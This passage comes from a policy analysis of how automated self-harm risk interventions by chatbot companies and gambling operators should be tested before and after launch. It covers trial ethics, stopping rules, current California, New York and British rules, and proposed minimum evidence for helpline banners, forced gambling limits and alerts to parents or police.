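But an intervention that costs the organisation little can still harm users. In the American outreach trial, a free online course that looked harmless probably increased self-harm. On a large service, even a small risk can affect many people. If a message led one reader in 10,000 to self-harm who would not otherwise have done so, it would harm 100 people for every million who saw it, and a trial of ordinary size would be too small to detect the effect. Acting immediately can also make it harder to evaluate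 the intervention later, as happened when the VA launched REACH VET everywhere.

### The case for testing first

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues advised against adopting either programme from the outreach trial, although both had looked like sensible extensions of existing care. If specialists in suicide prevention could not predict the result, a company's product team probably can't predict how a new crisis message will affect users.

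Trials are slow, so a chatbot company may replace its model before one ends. The company can partly avoid this problem by testing a policy that it can carry over to the next model, such as giving a referral and continuing the conversation. A more serious objection to requiring trials is that hardly any service has enough users to show an effect on suicide deaths. A rule that demanded such proof would block nearly every intervention, including those that work. Anyone who wants interventions tested first therefore has to accept evidence on suicide attempts, and sometimes on intermediate outcomes.

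### Whether it is ethical to withhold help

The Svenska Spel researchers thought it would be wrong to randomly withhold calls from high-risk gamblers. If an organisation knows that someone is in danger and can help, withholding that help for the sake of a study seems to treat the person as a means to an end.

The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the intervention helps. In the outreach trial, the patients who did not receive the skills course may have been better off.

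This reply is only as strong as the doubt about whether intervening helps. Someone in immediate danger should get emergency help even if that disrupts a trial. The doubt also shrinks as evidence comes in. The Norwegian trial makes it harder to justify a new study in which heavy gamblers get no call, although researchers could still compare different kinds of call.

A trial often doesn't have to take existing help away from anyone. It can give everyone that help and add something new for half of them. If staff can't reach everyone, choosing people at random is at least as fair as first come, first served, and it creates a control group without reducing the number of people who get help.

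The law sometimes requires an intervention regardless of the evidence for it. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a company can't lawfully run a trial there in which half of those users get no referral. It can still compare two ways of presenting the referral.

### Asking for more evidence when more is at stake

Some researchers already decide how many wrong flags to accept based on what a flag leads to. Zuromski and colleagues would accept fewer for welfare checks than for messages, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept more when a flag only brings extra help.

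Existing rules are graded too, but mostly by how sure the organisation is that the user is in danger. British gambling operators must take stronger action when a customer shows more or stronger indicators of harm. Under Adam's Law, any child who needs a crisis referral should get one, but extra steps apply only when the operator finds a credible and imminent threat. Even when a user is in danger, the intervention may not help. For example, a correct flag could lead to a message to a violent parent. A graded standard should therefore require better evidence both that the user is in danger and that the intervention will help as the intervention becomes more intrusive.

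One weakness of this approach is that it encourages timid measures. A company could show banners indefinitely because they require the least evidence. To prevent this, an organisation that launches a measure on thin evidence should have to show within about two years that the measure does some good, or replace it.

The most intrusive interventions are also the rarest, so evidence about them builds up slowly. Organisations will have to pool their cases, and until they do, a person should make each decision.

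### What the rules require now

| Rule | Protocol | Count | Proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Crisis referrals, yearly from July 2027 | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Yes, mostly from July 2027 | No | No, but audits must document tests of the protections |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes | No | No |
| British gambling rules | Yes | A minimum number of customer interactions | Evaluation, with no set standard |
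| US medical-device rules | Varies by device | No | Varies by route to market |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from running a companion chatbot unless they maintain and publish a protocol that includes crisis referrals. The yearly count of referrals will show very little about how well operators detect risk, because a total of 50,000 could come from a careful detector on a large service or a careless one on a small service. According to a committee analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required independent audits and reports of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject.

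The act requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Better measurement would make the flags more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the referrals help.

People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. A missed referral could therefore be expensive for a company, while an unnecessary one costs it almost nothing. This encourages companies to set a low threshold for intervening, which is reasonable for a banner but not for an intervention that could hurt people who were never at risk.

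Adam's Law adds rules for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version. Lecher also reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must do at least one of two things:

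- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child about it
- give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

The law comes closer than SB 243 to requiring proof, because auditors must document how the operator tested its protections. But the tests do not have to involve real users or measure harm, so simulated conversations might be enough. The first audits are due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

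New York's 2025 law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies that break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen features for users under 18, including flattery and messages that encourage secrecy, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. These bans protect children without requiring companies to identify which of them are at risk. However, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined.

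Of these rules, only the British ones make organisations evaluate their whole approach. The Gambling Commission requires operators to take all reasonable steps to evaluate it, for example by running trials, and to show the Commission the results. Operators must also check that they interact with at least as many customers as would be expected to have a gambling problem, based on the published rate. If the rate is 5%, a site with 100,000 customers should have at least 5,000 interactions. But if each interaction is with a different customer and only a third of the flags are correct, the site reaches about 1,700 of the 5,000 people with a problem.

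The Gambling Commission's guidance on evaluation has a bigger flaw, because the key measure it names is a reduction in indicators of harm after an intervention, which regression to the mean alone could produce. The guidance also lists customer retention as a possible sign of success, although operators profit from keeping customers whether or not those customers are safer.

American medical-device rules depend mainly on what a product's maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose or treat an illness can count as a device, but the law exempts some tools that support clinicians' decisions if the clinicians can check the reasoning. A general-purpose chatbot that shows a helpline number would usually fall outside these rules. Even for products that count as devices, a common route to market requires evidence of substantial equivalence to a product already on sale, and that evidence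 need not include a trial showing less self-harm. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device.

### What SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI ask for

Researchers have also agreed guidelines for describing studies of clinical AI. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial. In it, they should name the software version, describe its inputs and outputs, and explain how people will use the output and how errors will be analysed. For a suicide-risk model, they should therefore state who sees the flag, what that person should do next, and how the team will investigate missed cases.

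DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies done in real clinics after laboratory tests and before a full trial. It recommends that researchers report how staff used the system, how often they followed its advice, what errors and safety problems arose, and whether the team changed the software during the study. Simon and Shortreed wondered whether they had skipped this kind of early study before the outreach trial.

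Both guidelines concern what researchers disclose. Neither sets the level of evidence a programme must reach before launch, and a trial can follow both perfectly and still find no benefit.

### A procedure for gathering the evidence

The steps below, and the minimum standards given later for three interventions, are a proposal based on the evidence so far. No law or guideline sets them out in this form.

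1. Name the harm. Write down which harm the programme should reduce, over what period, and how large a reduction would justify it.
2. Run the detector silently. Let it flag users for several weeks without acting on the flags, while existing help continues as normal. Old records are safer for the first test, because a live run may reveal someone in danger. Decide beforehand who will respond if that happens.
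3. Count wrong flags by group, such as age, sex and language. A specificity of 99% in one language and 97% in another may sound similar, but it means three times as many wrong flags per user who is not at risk. Check missed cases too. With 100 true cases in a group and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 20 cases it is about 18.
4. Randomise users, or stagger the launch in a random order. The staged launch of Britain's financial risk assessments, reported by Dawson (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*, is not random because the largest operators go first. Differences between large and small operators could therefore look like effects of the checks.
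5. Follow users off the service through health, bank or survey data, including those who close their accounts.
6. Set a stopping rule before the first user enters the trial, and let an independent board apply it.
7. Publish the results whatever they are, along with the original plan.

A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and the board checks the results after 100 people have harmed themselves. If the intervention has no effect, about 50 of them should be in each group. The board might stop the trial if 65 or more are in the intervention group, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 trials.

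If the intervention doubled the risk, this rule would stop the trial about two times in three. It would rarely stop the trial for an increase as small as the 29% in the outreach trial, because only about 56 of the 100 people would then be in the intervention group. The board should therefore check more than once, and the trial still has to run long enough to detect smaller harms.

### Who should hold the data

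An operator that profits from heavy use should not be the only one to judge whether its programme reduces heavy use. The Norwegian phone calls, for instance, cost the operator much more in lost revenue than in staff time. Marionneau, Ruohio and Karlsson (2023), in *Gambling harm prevention and harm reduction in online environments*, argue that regulators and independent researchers need to be involved in developing operators' AI tools. Otherwise, companies could use the same tools to manipulate players. A marketing department could also use a safety team's list of customers who chase their losses.

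An independent public body or university should therefore hold the trial data, including the record of who was in which group. The operator would supply pseudonymised usage data, which the independent body would link to records of harm. The operator could check the results for factual errors but not block publication, and its marketing staff should have no access to the flags. Operators could fund the evaluation through a levy so that no company chooses its own evaluator.

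California's rules fall short of this. Under Adam's Law, the company arranges the audit and publishes only a high-level summary, and any full report the attorney general obtains stays confidential. Earlier drafts, summarized on a CalMatters bill-tracking page (2026), would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits. The law also restricts how companies share children's personal information. It allows sharing needed to protect users' safety but does not mention research, so a cautious company might refuse to give data to independent researchers. Legislators should add an explicit exception for approved studies.

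### Minimum evidence for three interventions

| Intervention | Before full launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Working numbers for each country, enough helpline capacity, a quick test that users notice and understand it | Randomised comparisons of designs, helpline contacts, follow-up surveys, users who leave |
| Forced gambling limit | A silent run, a survey showing that flagged customers have more problems than others, a trial showing lower total losses | Losses elsewhere, debt, gambling problems, appeals by group |
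| Alert to a parent or the police | Human review, a high positive predictive value in every group, a trial against a less intrusive response | The outcome of every alert, including injuries, detentions and loss of trust |

A company can launch a helpline banner without a trial, because the banner asks little of users and the law often requires a referral anyway. The company should still check first that the helpline can handle more calls. If a million people see the banner and 1% of them call, the helpline gets 10,000 extra calls, and longer queues could hurt people who would have called without the banner. After launch, the company should keep comparing designs and drop any that make users less likely to seek help.

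A forced gambling limit needs more evidence because it overrides the customer's choice and could push people to illegal sites. But an operator can lift a mistaken limit within days, so one good trial with some of its customers should be enough. The trial needs to measure customers' total gambling losses, including those on other sites. British rules already oblige operators to act on strong indicators of harm, so trials there can compare two sizes of limit, or test limits on customers with weaker indicators. British customers can contest automated decisions, and the share of appeals that succeed in each group is a useful check on the detector.

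The operator should compare its targeted limit with one that covers everyone. Marionneau and colleagues conclude that measures for the whole population are the most effective, and cite Norway's state-run online casino, which closes between 3 and 7 am. Adam's Law similarly limits children's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a linked parent changes the settings.

An alert to a parent needs the strongest evidence of the three, along with a call to the police, because nobody can take it back. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are correct. In 250 of those families, the parents respond well and the child's risk of serious self-harm falls by 4 percentage points. In the other 50, they respond badly and the risk rises by 10 points. The 700 wrong alerts damage trust and raise each child's risk by 0.7 points. These figures are invented, but they show how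 easily the benefit can disappear:

(250 × 0.04) − (50 × 0.10) − (700 × 0.007) ≈ 10 − 5 − 5 = 0

California's exception for alerts that risk serious harm to the child is sensible, but a company may know nothing about the parent beyond what the child has typed. Reviewers should look for signs of abuse before they send an alert, and children should know from the start that an alert is possible.

Adam's Law could make a fair randomized trial possible. When a child faces an imminent threat, a company can comply by either giving the child direct access to a crisis line or notifying a linked parent. A company could therefore give all these children crisis-line access and randomly choose which linked parents to notify too. Every child would get help, and the trial would show whether notifying a parent adds any benefit. An ethics board would have to approve the trial, and reviewers would need the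 power to notify a parent whenever they thought a child's life depended on it. The law also requires companies to keep records of conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm for at least three years after notifying a parent, which would help with follow-up.

Given the current evidence, no detector should call the police by itself. Alerts from school monitoring software have already led to involuntary hospital assessments, and nobody has shown that such interventions reduce self-harm. A trained person should decide whether to call, and should do so only when the danger seems immediate and nothing less intrusive would work in time. If a local mental health crisis team can respond as quickly, it should go instead of the police. The company should record what the responders found and, where possible, ask the user some weeks later whether the visit helped and whether they would still tell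 anyone about suicidal thoughts.
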